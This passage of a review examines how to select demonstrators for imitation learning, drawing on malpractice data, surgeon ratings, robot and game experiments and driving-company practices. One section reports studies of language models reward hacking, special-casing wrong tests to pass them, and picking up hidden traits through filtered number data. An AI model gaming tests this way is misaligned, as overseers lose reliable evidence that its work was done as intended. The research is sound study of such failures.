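As with drivers, a bad record is much more informative than a clean one. Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, analyzed 66,426 claims that US physicians or their insurers paid between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of physicians accounted for 32% of the claims. If the claims had been spread at random across roughly 880,000 physicians, those with two or more claims would have accounted for only 7% of the total.

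Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016) reports that, compared with physicians who had one paid claim, those with three had three times the risk of another and those with six or more had over 12 times the risk. Physicians with three paid claims had a 24% chance of another within two years.

Those comparisons leave out physicians with no claims. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, included them by following all US physicians from one five-year period to the next.

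| Paid claims, 2009–13 | Physicians | Share with a paid claim, 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% |
| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% |
| All | 881,876 | 3.8% |

Physicians with one claim were more than three times as likely as the average physician to have a later claim, while those with clean records were only 13% less likely than average. Physicians with clean records still made up 83% of those with later claims.

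Filtering by claims still works better than filtering by car crashes. Dropping the 4.5% of physicians with any past claims lowers the share with later claims by 13%, or nearly 3% for each 1% dropped, compared with about 0.5% for the California crash filter. Dropping only the 0.6% with two or more claims lowers the share by 3.5%.

Specialty explains only part of the difference in claims between physicians. Studdert and colleagues found that neurosurgeons had four times the risk of repeat claims that psychiatrists had. But in Illinois, Hyman and colleagues compared physicians who had one earlier claim with those who had none, and found that the first group's risk of later claims was 3.1 times as high in high-risk specialties and 4.2 times as high in other specialties. The pattern did not depend on whether states published past claims, which counts against the idea that lawyers simply target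 physicians with a known record.

Caseload is a more serious problem because Hyman and colleagues didn't know how many patients each physician saw. They argue that each physician serves as their own control if practice patterns stay stable. But stable differences in caseload would produce the same result, just as stable differences in mileage can for drivers.

Physicians who accept riskier patients may also attract more claims. Boodman (2016) reports that Studdert acknowledged this but thought substandard care was the obvious candidate to explain the rest. Hyman and colleagues add that some physicians may be sued because they communicate badly. Poor communication would matter for a system that learns to talk to patients, but not for one that learns only to operate.

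### Adjusting for sicker patients

To compare surgeons fairly, hospitals and regulators estimate how many deaths to expect among each surgeon's patients. Suppose one surgeon has 2 deaths among 100 patients with an average predicted risk of 2%, and another has 6 deaths among 100 patients with an average predicted risk of 8%. A filter on raw death rates would favor the first surgeon, even though the first has as many deaths as expected and the second has 25% fewer than expected.

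Comparing the deaths among a surgeon's patients with the number a risk model predicts is like comparing a driver's crashes with the number expected on the same roads. The comparison depends on what the risk model includes. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), warns that models miss some of what makes patients sicker, which can penalize hospitals that treat poor people or accept difficult referrals. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* points out that if a model predicts too few deaths among the sickest patients, the doctors who treat them look worse than they are.

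### Whether surgeons avoid hard cases

Critics of published death rates argue that surgeons protect their records by turning away the patients most likely to die. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform bypass surgery on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. The state published deaths only for bypass surgery. In another New York survey, reported by Robeznieks (2005), almost 80% of cardiologists who open blocked arteries said publication had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

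Treatment records give some support to the charge that report cards lead providers to select patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) found that they did so in New York and Pennsylvania, and that health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker people.

Defenders of New York's program cite other figures. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* describes a study in which the share of New York residents who went out of state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. That share should have risen if surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients. Elderly heart attack patients became more likely to get the operation. Deaths after bypass fell by 33% among the state's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationwide. These results are hard to reconcile with widespread refusal to operate, though they don't rule out that surgeons refused some of the very sickest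 patients.

The best evidence against avoidance comes from England. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, studied 111,431 people with bowel cancer, including those who never had surgery, to see whether surgeons had begun turning patients away. The share who had a major operation was 63.3% before publication began and 63.2% afterward. Among patients having planned operations, the predicted death rate stayed at 2.7%, while the actual rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. English surgeons may have felt less pressure than those in New York, since their low caseloads made them unlikely to be flagged.

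Surgeons can also improve their figures by recording patients as sicker than they are. Vallance and colleagues found no sign of this in England, where audit staff entered the data. But they cite a New York study in which changes in how hospitals recorded risk could explain about 40% of the fall in risk-adjusted deaths.

Where surgeons do avoid hard cases, a filter for clean records would favor them, just as it favors drivers who avoid difficult conditions.

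### Rating surgeons from video

Judging people by how they work doesn't require waiting for rare harms to occur. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose video they were watching, rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with results for 10,343 patients.

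Patients of surgeons in the bottom quarter had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the top quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%. Death records would have taken a long time to reveal this gap. After 100 operations, a surgeon with the higher death rate would have a 77% chance of having had no patient deaths, compared with 95% for one with the lower rate.

Each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the surgeons chose their own videos. Better-rated surgeons may also have worked in better hospitals, and a clone could not copy the hospital. Later studies support a link between rated skill and results in some other operations. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* found that patients of surgeons rated higher for robot-assisted kidney surgery were less likely to be readmitted or to have cancer at the edge of the removed tissue.

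Surgeons' skill ratings don't always predict their results on a different task. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether 20 surgeons' ratings in gastric bypass predicted their results in sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler weight-loss operation. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter.

Ratings of surgeons performing the simpler operation itself were linked to only some of its outcomes. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) found no significant correlation between ratings of 25 surgeons' videos and overall complications. But the top-rated quarter of surgeons reoperated on 0.24% of patients, compared with 0.92% for the bottom quarter, and their patients had less bleeding. A driving company that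 used expert reviewers would therefore need to check whether their ratings predict the particular crashes it wants to prevent, separately for tasks such as merging onto highways and turning across traffic.

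## Experiments on copying selected demonstrators

Insurance and hospital records show how well a clean record predicts later harm, but not how a learner who copies people with clean records will behave. Experiments with people, games, robots and language models test this copying directly. In nearly all of these experiments, failures were far more common than car crashes are, so the results mostly show what selecting demonstrators can achieve when there are many labeled failures.

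### Copying people who got lucky

In *Imitation and luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2009) asked people to make a risky decision after seeing what others had chosen in the same situation and how much they had earned. Many participants copied the highest earners, most of whom had taken a large risk and been lucky. The participants who copied them therefore took larger risks too.

One of the tasks was the takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a firm whose value only the owner knows. In the standard version, the firm is worth between 0 and 100 to the owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more than that to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid above the firm's value to them, so a bid of 60 buys only firms worth less than 60 to their owners. On average, these firms are worth 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. A successful buyer loses a quarter of the bid on average,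 whatever its size, so the best choice is to bid nothing. But a lucky buyer can gain up to half the bid, so the largest gains go to people who bid high.

A practice that usually helps and rarely does harm can spread in the same way. Suppose a shortcut across a blind junction saves five minutes on 999 trips in 1,000, and on the remaining trip ends in a crash as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. On average, the shortcut loses about five minutes a trip. But anyone who watches 100 of these trips has a 90% chance of seeing no crash. If half of drivers take the shortcut, and each new driver watches five others and copies whoever arrives first, 97% of the new drivers will take it. Nearly everyone who learns from them will take it too.

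Selecting drivers only by their crash records would not spread the shortcut. If every driver makes 100 trips and only the shortcut causes crashes, keeping the drivers with clean records lowers the share who take it from 50% to 47.5%. But if the company then keeps the fastest half of those drivers, 95% of the ones it keeps will take the shortcut. Speed can be measured on every trip, but crashes are rare, so a company that selects for both will mostly select for speed.

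Denrell and Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability when people can reach the most extreme results only through luck. Imitating them can then be a mistake.

Suppose 9,000 steady people score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 erratic people score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 3. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, 88% of the people who score above 4 are erratic, while 93% of those who score between 2 and 3 are steady. Someone choosing whom to imitate would therefore do better to copy people with good scores than people with the best scores. A clean crash record is the best possible score, and people can get one by hardly driving, just as some hospitals had no deaths because they rarely operated.

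### Sharing the credit within a group

A crash usually involves more than one driver, so the outcome is shared by a group. Working out how much each member contributed to it is called the credit assignment problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues address this problem with the Exchange Value. When all groups are the same size, an agent's Exchange Value is the average score of the groups that include the agent minus the average score of the groups that don't.

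Suppose three careful drivers and one careless driver meet in pairs. A pair of careful drivers has 1 incident per 1,000 encounters, and any pair that includes the careless driver has 3. The score is the negative of the number of incidents, so higher is better.

| Driver | Average score of pairs with this driver | Average score of pairs without this driver | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each careful driver | −1.67 | −2.33 | +0.67 |
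| The careless driver | −3.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

A careful driver looks more than half as dangerous as the careless one in the raw counts, because one in three of a careful driver's encounters is with the careless driver. The careful drivers have Exchange Values above zero, and the careless driver's is well below zero. Exchange Values always add up to zero because they measure each agent against the others.

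Economists usually divide credit with the Shapley value, which averages how much a group's score changes when a member joins it. Calculating it requires scores for groups of different sizes, which often don't exist. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of football, where a team never has twelve players on the field. Both measures rank the agents in the same order when a developer can calculate them.

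The cloning method, EV2BC, copies only agents whose Exchange Value is above a threshold c. Its objective is

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s) × 1(EV > c),

where the last factor is 1 if the agent who took the action is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This is a person filter with a fairer label. Raising c gives better demonstrators but less data.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared EV2BC with plain behavior cloning and with a group filter, which keeps the episodes in which the whole group scored well. This filter keeps the behavior of bad agents whose partners made up for them and discards that of good agents whose partners failed. For StarCraft, a combat game, they recorded 100 random teams drawn from 200 agents of varying ability, taken from different stages of training. They also used Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with simulated and human players. EV2BC copied the top third of agents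 in StarCraft and the top half in Overcooked.

| Game and data | Plain cloning | Group filter | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room, a quarter of agents adversarial | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room, human players | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
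| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, agents of mixed quality | 15.4 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, a quarter of agents adversarial | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, human players | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |

EV2BC did best in every row except Coordination Ring with adversarial agents, where the group filter scored 14.6 and EV2BC scored 12.4. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across five training runs, which was about 2.5 for each method, so it may be due to chance.

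Group filters should work worse as groups get larger. If a quarter of agents are harmful, 56% of random pairs have no harmful agents, compared with only 6% of groups of ten. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the methods in a simulated society that draws on a shared resource. EV2BC left twice as much of the resource as the group filter did with groups of three, and 2.4 times as much with groups of ten.

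Driving was the paper's main example, but none of the tests used driving data or involved a rare event. In the tests, every episode's score gave some information about the agents in it. On real roads, nearly all encounters end without a crash, so drivers with clean records would still have nearly equal scores.

Exchange Values also separate two agents only if each appears with other partners. If two strangers collide and neither has another crash, they get about the same Exchange Value, even if one was stationary at a red light. The method would shift blame toward the other driver only if that driver went on to hit more people. Police reports and video would usually show who was at fault much sooner.

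In the human Overcooked data, players got a new ID for every game, so the researchers couldn't track anyone across games. They grouped players by how often they took each action in common situations, tried many groupings, and chose the one whose Exchange Values varied most. A driving company could also pool drivers of similar style, which would give each group more crashes than any one driver has. But when crashes are rare, the grouping with the most variation could be the one that happens to put most of the crashes together. The company would need to check the groups against later crashes.

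### Removing demonstrations that caused damage

In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) tested an episode filter on household robots. Their simulator starts each object at a health score of 100 and lowers the score when force, heat or liquid exceeds what the object can stand. People operated a simulated robot to record demonstrations of five tasks, such as putting a cereal box on a shelf next to fragile items. For half of the demonstrations, they could see the health scores as they worked. The episode filter dropped every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95.

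Policies trained on all the demonstrations usually finished the task but often caused damage. On a countertop-wiping task, the unfiltered policy succeeded every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. Filtering increased safe completion considerably and reduced overall completion only slightly. On the shelving task, the filtered policy more often put the box toward the side of the shelf with no fragile items.

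The researchers then transferred policies for two tasks to a real robot and ran each policy 20 times.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Behaved unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations made without health scores | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Trained on both kinds of demonstrations, after filtering | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The safer policy completed 13 attempts safely and the other completed 1, a difference too large to put down to chance. But besides using the filter, the safer policy learned from demonstrations by people who could see the damage they were causing, and the other policy did not. The simulations isolate the effect of the filter by comparing all the demonstrations with the filtered ones, whereas the real-robot test has no such comparison.

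The episode filter worked here because damage was common and depended heavily on what the operator did. Suppose half of the demonstrators take a route past the fragile items and cause damage 80% of the time, while the other half take a clear route and cause damage 10% of the time. If the filter drops every episode with damage, 82% of the remaining episodes take the clear route, and a clone's damage rate falls from 45% to 23%. In the earlier driving example, where crashes were rare, the same kind of filter lowered crash risk by only 0.005%.

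The damage label was also much better than a crash record. The simulator registered every impact, so none went unreported, and it tracked damage moment by moment. This allowed a finer filter that removed only the moments followed by damage within the next eight steps. The filter keeps more data than dropping whole episodes, but Balaji and colleagues call it myopic because it can miss a mistake that causes damage later. Such a filter could miss tailgating, for example, because a driver often starts following too closely minutes before the car ahead brakes.

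Labeling episodes by whether they completed the task would have missed most of the damage. The researchers also tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia. It opened a microwave door in 92% of its attempts, but only 4% of all attempts succeeded without damage.

A developer with a damage measure this good can use it to penalize damage directly through reinforcement learning, as well as to filter demonstrations. On a simulated task of moving a cup of water, this raised a clone's rate of safe completion from 20% to 100%. The clone had learned from an equal mix of safe and unsafe demonstrations, so reinforcement learning removed unsafe behavior that it had learned by imitation.

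### Judging demonstrators without outcomes

If outcomes are too rare to be useful, a developer might try to judge people by their actions alone. Beliaev and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, ILEED, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. As *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* explains, ILEED estimates how expert each demonstrator is while it learns the policy. This makes it less sensitive to data of mixed quality.

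A method without outcome data can only compare people's actions with one another. This works if people share good driving habits and their mistakes differ, but it fails for bad habits that nearly everyone shares. If 99.5% of drivers roll through stop signs, the method is likely to rate the few who stop as inexpert.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* proposes a simpler score that rates a demonstration by how smoothly the robot arm moves. Inexperienced operators tend to overshoot and correct themselves, which adds rapid changes to the motion. The researchers tested the score on demonstrations that already had quality ratings from 1 to 3. In a can-moving task, after they dropped the half with the worst smoothness scores, the remaining demonstrations had an average rating of 2.53, compared with 1.99 for dropping half at random and 2.67 for the best possible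 choice.

Smoothness can also be misleading, because a robot can drop an object smoothly and a driver can follow too closely for years without braking hard. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* tested seven quality scores on simulated demonstrations of a robot carrying an object, with defects planted in some of them. In one experiment, the robot let go of the object halfway in 40% of the demonstrations. A smoothness score rated a clean demonstration above a defective one only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

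The experiment also measured how much better labels would help. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data stayed the same.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations, 40% defective | 36.0% |
| Kept by the smoothness score | 27.3% |
| Kept by agreement with the average path | 37.3% |
| Kept by similarity to the nearest other demonstrations | 48.0% |
| Only clean demonstrations | 62.7% |

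Agreement with the average path picked the clean demonstration 76% of the time, and similarity to the nearest demonstrations picked it 86% of the time. Only similarity improved the policy much, and it closed less than half of the gap. So a developer can know that a score identifies bad demonstrators fairly well and still not know how much filtering by it will help. The test used a simple simulator and three training runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

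In another experiment, the defects were shaky movements, cut-off recordings and detours. These did less harm, and a general outlier detector recovered almost all of the lost performance. According to the paper, small random errors cancel out as demonstrations accumulate, much as individual players' odd mistakes did in the chess models. Letting go early is a consistent error in a particular situation, so more data doesn't remove it. Tailgating and rolling through stop signs are also consistent errors.

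*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) followed up with a harder case in which 64 of 80 demonstrations dropped the object. Each filter kept 60 demonstrations, so at least 44 of them were defective. On one task, filtering still raised success from 11% to between 86% and 92%, depending on the method. On another, it raised success from 13% to between 23% and 48%, while training only on clean demonstrations gave 97%. A filter can therefore help a great deal without removing most of the bad data, but the benefit varies widely. Results also varied between training runs, in one case from 0% to 100% for the same filter.

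Bedi wanted to test scoring each phase of the task separately, using the best score for that phase, and then averaging the results. This never gave the best policy. The defect appeared only while the robot was lifting the object, so averaging in the other three phases weakened the signal. A driving score that averages many kinds of events could similarly weaken the signal from the kind that predicts serious crashes.

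### Learning severity from caution

People also show how dangerous they think something is by how carefully they act. Even if no one is hurt, an observer who sees a driver slow to a crawl beside a playground learns something about how bad it would be to hit a child. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) builds this idea into inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrators' behavior to infer what they want.

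Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has trouble telling a disaster from a nuisance. If a person always walks around both puddles and cliffs, an observer can't tell from the routes alone which is worse. Hanslope and Aitchison used a small grid with a cliff along one side, where a player sometimes slips and moves in a random direction. The player can give up some reward to take more care. At care level c, the chance of moving as intended is 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halves the chance of slipping.

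A simplified version shows how the choice of care reveals severity. Suppose each level of care costs 1 point and a quarter of slips send the player over the edge, at a cost of D points. Moving from level c − 1 to level c lowers the chance of falling by 2^(−c)/4, which is worth paying for if

D × 2^(−c)/4 ≥ 1.

Someone who stops at level 5 must therefore consider a fall as bad as losing between 128 and 256 points, and someone who stops at level 8 must consider it as bad as losing between 1,024 and 2,048. Each extra level of care doubles the implied loss, so even a rough measurement of care can distinguish disasters from nuisances.

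In the experiment, a method that ignored how carefully the player acted was given 10,000 computer-generated games. It located the cliff but greatly underestimated how bad falling was. A method that took care into account came close to the right severity after 100 games by an expert computer player. From ten games by a human, one of the paper's authors, it also inferred that falling was very bad, although its estimates varied a lot.

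This approach is especially useful for rare harms because it does not need any to occur. It can learn from every trip past a playground, even though almost none ends in a crash. But the game displayed the player's care level and its price, and on a road a developer would have to infer both from speed, distance and attention. The method also learns only what demonstrators believe. If most drivers think that glancing at a phone is harmless, their behavior will imply that it is, so the method depends on having careful experts to watch.

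### When filtering removes useful data

Even bad demonstrations may help train a policy. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* notes that inexperienced operators provide recovery strategies and cover more situations, whether or not they complete the task. In robot experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues, adding the worst operators' data helped one policy and hurt another.

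Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, scored demonstrations by how much training on them would help a policy predict a few examples of good behavior. To compute the scores, they compared how each recorded action would change the model with how the good examples would change it. In a simulation with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, a policy trained on the top-scoring half succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. With a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 87% and 57%.

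The policies did worse when the researchers chose individual moments instead of whole demonstrations. Choosing by score selected too many moments of the robot grasping the object and too few of it reaching for the object, so the training data covered less of the task. Keeping too few demonstrations also reduced coverage, and Lee and colleagues recommend trying several amounts.

A driving company could use a score like this without crash labels, since it needs only a small set of good examples. The result would depend on how the company chose them. It might use expert reviewers, like the surgeons who rated one another's videos. Examples taken from drivers with clean records would have the same weakness as the records.

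In *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) compared dropping demonstrations with correcting their labels. They gave 30% of a robot's demonstrations the wrong instruction, such as "place" for a recording of picking something up, and their method found most of the errors. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Treatment of flagged demonstrations | All tasks | Placing an object |
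|---|---|---|
| Left in with wrong labels | 73.8% | 50% |
| Dropped | 78.8% | 40% |
| Kept with corrected labels | 90.0% | 65% |

Removing the flagged demonstrations raised the average but lowered success at placing objects from 50% to 40%. Holk and colleagues suggest that placing depends more on having many examples of precise movement, but each placing figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the decline could be chance. Correcting the labels worked better than removing the demonstrations on both measures.

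These demonstrations were mislabeled but showed nothing harmful. The closest case in driving is someone who loses a clean record because another driver hit them. Correcting that person's label keeps good driving that would be lost by dropping them. A company with video of its demonstrators' crashes would gain more from checking who was at fault than from applying a stricter filter.

### Traits that survive the filter

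Language models allow a stricter test, because researchers can remove every bad output from the training data. Azarbal and colleagues did this for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program counted as a hack if it made a special exception to pass a test.

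GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time when given a prompt that encouraged hacking. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem with this prompt, selected ones without hacks, and used another model and manual checks to catch any hacks that remained. They then trained the model on the 146 solutions left. When they kept the encouraging prompt in the training data, the model hacked less afterward. When they removed the prompt, it hacked more than before training, even though the training solutions contained no hacks.

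The likely reason is that the filter judged only the final programs, while the training data also contained the model's reasoning. The model mentioned test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote an honest program. With the prompt removed, training taught the model to think this way without being asked.

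A reader of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested that the filter might also leave mostly hard-to-hack problems. Azarbal and colleagues replied that, with ten tries per problem, they could often find an honest solution even where hacking was common. They had not trained a model on the programs without the reasoning. Doing so would help show whether the model learned the habit from the reasoning.

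The effect also depended on how much a model already hacked. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack.

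An episode filter on driving has the same weakness, as the tailgater's 399 crash-free trips showed. Driving recordings can also lack context, like the missing prompt. Suppose a courier drives aggressively only when late, and the recordings don't include the delivery schedule. A clone can't learn that the aggression depends on the deadline, so it will sometimes drive aggressively for no reason. Removing the courier's crashes from the data would not change that.

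*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) in which researchers told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. A filter for mentions of the animal could not have caught this, because the training data contained only numbers.

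Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in models whose weights are public. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. The effect weakened or vanished if the addition was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a short text that describes what the model is. The next table gives the highest share of answers that named a wolf, across eight sizes of LoRA addition, for students of a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

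| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |

A student trained as "ChatGPT" named wolves almost every time under that prompt and almost never under the "Qwen" prompt. A developer who tested the student only as "Qwen" would have concluded that the filter had worked. Other traits, such as a preference for dolphins, didn't transfer, and Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, showed no subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training method, so it isn't clear whether the same limits apply there.

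Human drivers are unlikely to pass on traits subliminally. Azarbal and colleagues expected subliminal effects to carry over only between copies of the same base model, and used other models to check for them. The risk is greater when the demonstrator is an AI system, as when a company trains a new driving model on the output of an older version. If the older version has a known fault, dropping all of its output is safer than removing only the outputs that show the fault.

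Azarbal and others later reversed the procedure. They generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train the model on those answers with a more tolerant prompt, so that the good behavior carries over to situations that allow bad behavior. The experiment in which robot operators could see health scores was similar, since the policies trained on their demonstrations never received the scores. A driving company could record people under conditions that make them careful, such as a coach in the car and no deadline, and leave those conditions out of the training data.

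## How developers of driving systems choose demonstrators

Developers who have described how they choose demonstrators mostly judge how people drive, not whether they have crashed. Tesla grades short video clips, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto picks owners who drive smoothly, and the German company Yaak records driving instructors. In the accounts below, none mentions choosing drivers by crash history or insurance claims. Many developers also add training that penalizes collisions directly, usually in simulation.

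### Grading clips at Tesla

*AI for cars* (Isaacson, 2023), an excerpt from a biography of Elon Musk, describes how Tesla's software learned from video of people driving. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff explains that the system doesn't have to drive like an average customer, because Tesla used only clips in which a person had handled the situation well. Human labelers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". *Cars that learn from humans* reproduces the same chapter.

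Grading clips is an episode filter, but it judges conduct instead of harm, so it can distinguish between clips in which nothing went wrong. This matters most for bad habits that nearly everyone shares. Keeping only drivers with clean records would hardly change the share who come to a full stop at stop signs. Graders could raise that share to 100% by rejecting every rolling stop, but if only 0.5% of drivers stop fully, they would have to review about 200 clips for each one they kept. That would be expensive, because Tesla's team found that the network worked poorly with fewer than a million clips.

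Clip grades also depend on what the grader can see and what the grader values. A driver who tailgates can still get five stars from passengers for a smooth, polite ride. When surgeons rated one another's videos, researchers compared the ratings with patients' complications. The chapter doesn't describe a similar comparison between Tesla's grades and crashes.

Musk chose to measure progress by the number of miles the cars drove between human interventions. Interventions are much more common than crashes, but they don't always mean the car did something dangerous. On a 25-minute test drive in April 2023, Musk intervened only by tapping the accelerator when the car seemed too cautious, for example at a four-way stop. If such taps count as interventions, a car scores worse for being cautious.

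Tesla's labelers now also review the system's own driving. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former labelers, who described marking good and bad driving in clips from cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. One team focused on near misses with pedestrians. Five of the former labelers said that clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others treated it as a low priority. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. If the account is right, Tesla may do little to correct a bad habit even after labelers identify it.

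### Smooth drivers and driving instructors

Li Auto selects drivers as well as clips. In KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, Lang Xianpeng, a Li Auto vice president, says that the company's teams defined a good driver through their own subjective evaluations. Even highly skilled drivers fell short if they often accelerated or braked sharply, swerved, or triggered automatic emergency braking. About 24,000 people, 3% of Li Auto's 800,000 owners, qualified. Lang gave the same figure in an interview with Chai (2024), *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla*, and called these owners "experienced drivers".

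This is a person filter with a surrogate label, much like an insurer's telematics score. Its value depends on how closely harsh maneuvers track crash risk. Suppose crash risk follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a spread of 0.5. If the logarithms of risk and of the driving score have a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring 3% of drivers have about half the average crash risk. If the correlation is 0.2, their risk is about a quarter below average. Li Auto gave no crash figures in its interviews that would show which correlation is closer to the real one.

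Such a strict filter also leaves few examples of emergency braking. To address this gap, Li Auto's software generates similar scenarios in simulation when a driver takes over from the system, and a new model must pass tests on them before release. The company also uses a few hand-written rules to block extreme actions, such as turning the steering wheel 180 degrees.

Yaak chooses demonstrators by profession. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes a public dataset from 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. The instructors have at least 10,000 hours of teaching experience, and the learners have 10 to 50 hours of driving. Yaak describes the instructors' driving as having "zero driving mistakes", but this is an assumption rather than a finding from their crash records.

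The design does solve one problem with crash records. Instructors and learners perform the same driving tasks in the same places, so differences in their driving are unlikely to come from the roads they use. According to Yaak's *A novel test for autonomy*, instructors also repeat their usual lesson routes at different times of day and in different seasons. A developer who compared drivers' crash records would have to adjust for roads, times of day and seasons afterward.

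Yaak also records failures, but it uses them to train a model that rates driving. In Yaak's *SafetyAI*, instructors demonstrate good driving on complex routes known for high incident rates, and during lessons they log incidents and rate learners. The rating model learns from these judgments, and Yaak uses it to adjust the driving model. The driving model therefore learns what to avoid partly from learners' mistakes, which a filter would discard.

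Demonstrations from good instructors didn't prevent an error caused by Yaak's training method. The model received the car's recent actions as input, so it learned to predict braking only after the car had started to brake. Hiding some of those actions during training forced the model to rely on traffic lights and other reasons to stop.

### Adding a penalty for collisions

Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that plain behavior cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They altered recorded drives to include events such as collisions and driving off the road, and added penalties for them.

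Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveDPO* why imitation alone is a poor guide to safety. Many systems learn by minimizing the distance between their path and the human's. If the human brakes to a stop just behind another car, stopping a meter too early gets the same penalty as stopping a meter too late, however good the demonstrator is, although only the second may cause a crash.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of driving by a fleet in San Francisco. Their policy maximizes

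expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | s),

where λ sets the weight on imitating the recorded drivers. The reward covers only safety. If the nearest other vehicle is d meters away, the collision part is min(d − 1, 0), so the penalty starts at one meter and grows as the gap closes. A similar term keeps the car away from the edge of the road. These graded penalties led to fewer failures than a penalty for actual collisions and road departures alone, probably because they also carry information about close calls.

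The researchers tested policies on ten-second segments of recorded traffic and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. A separate model rated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
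|---|---|---|---|
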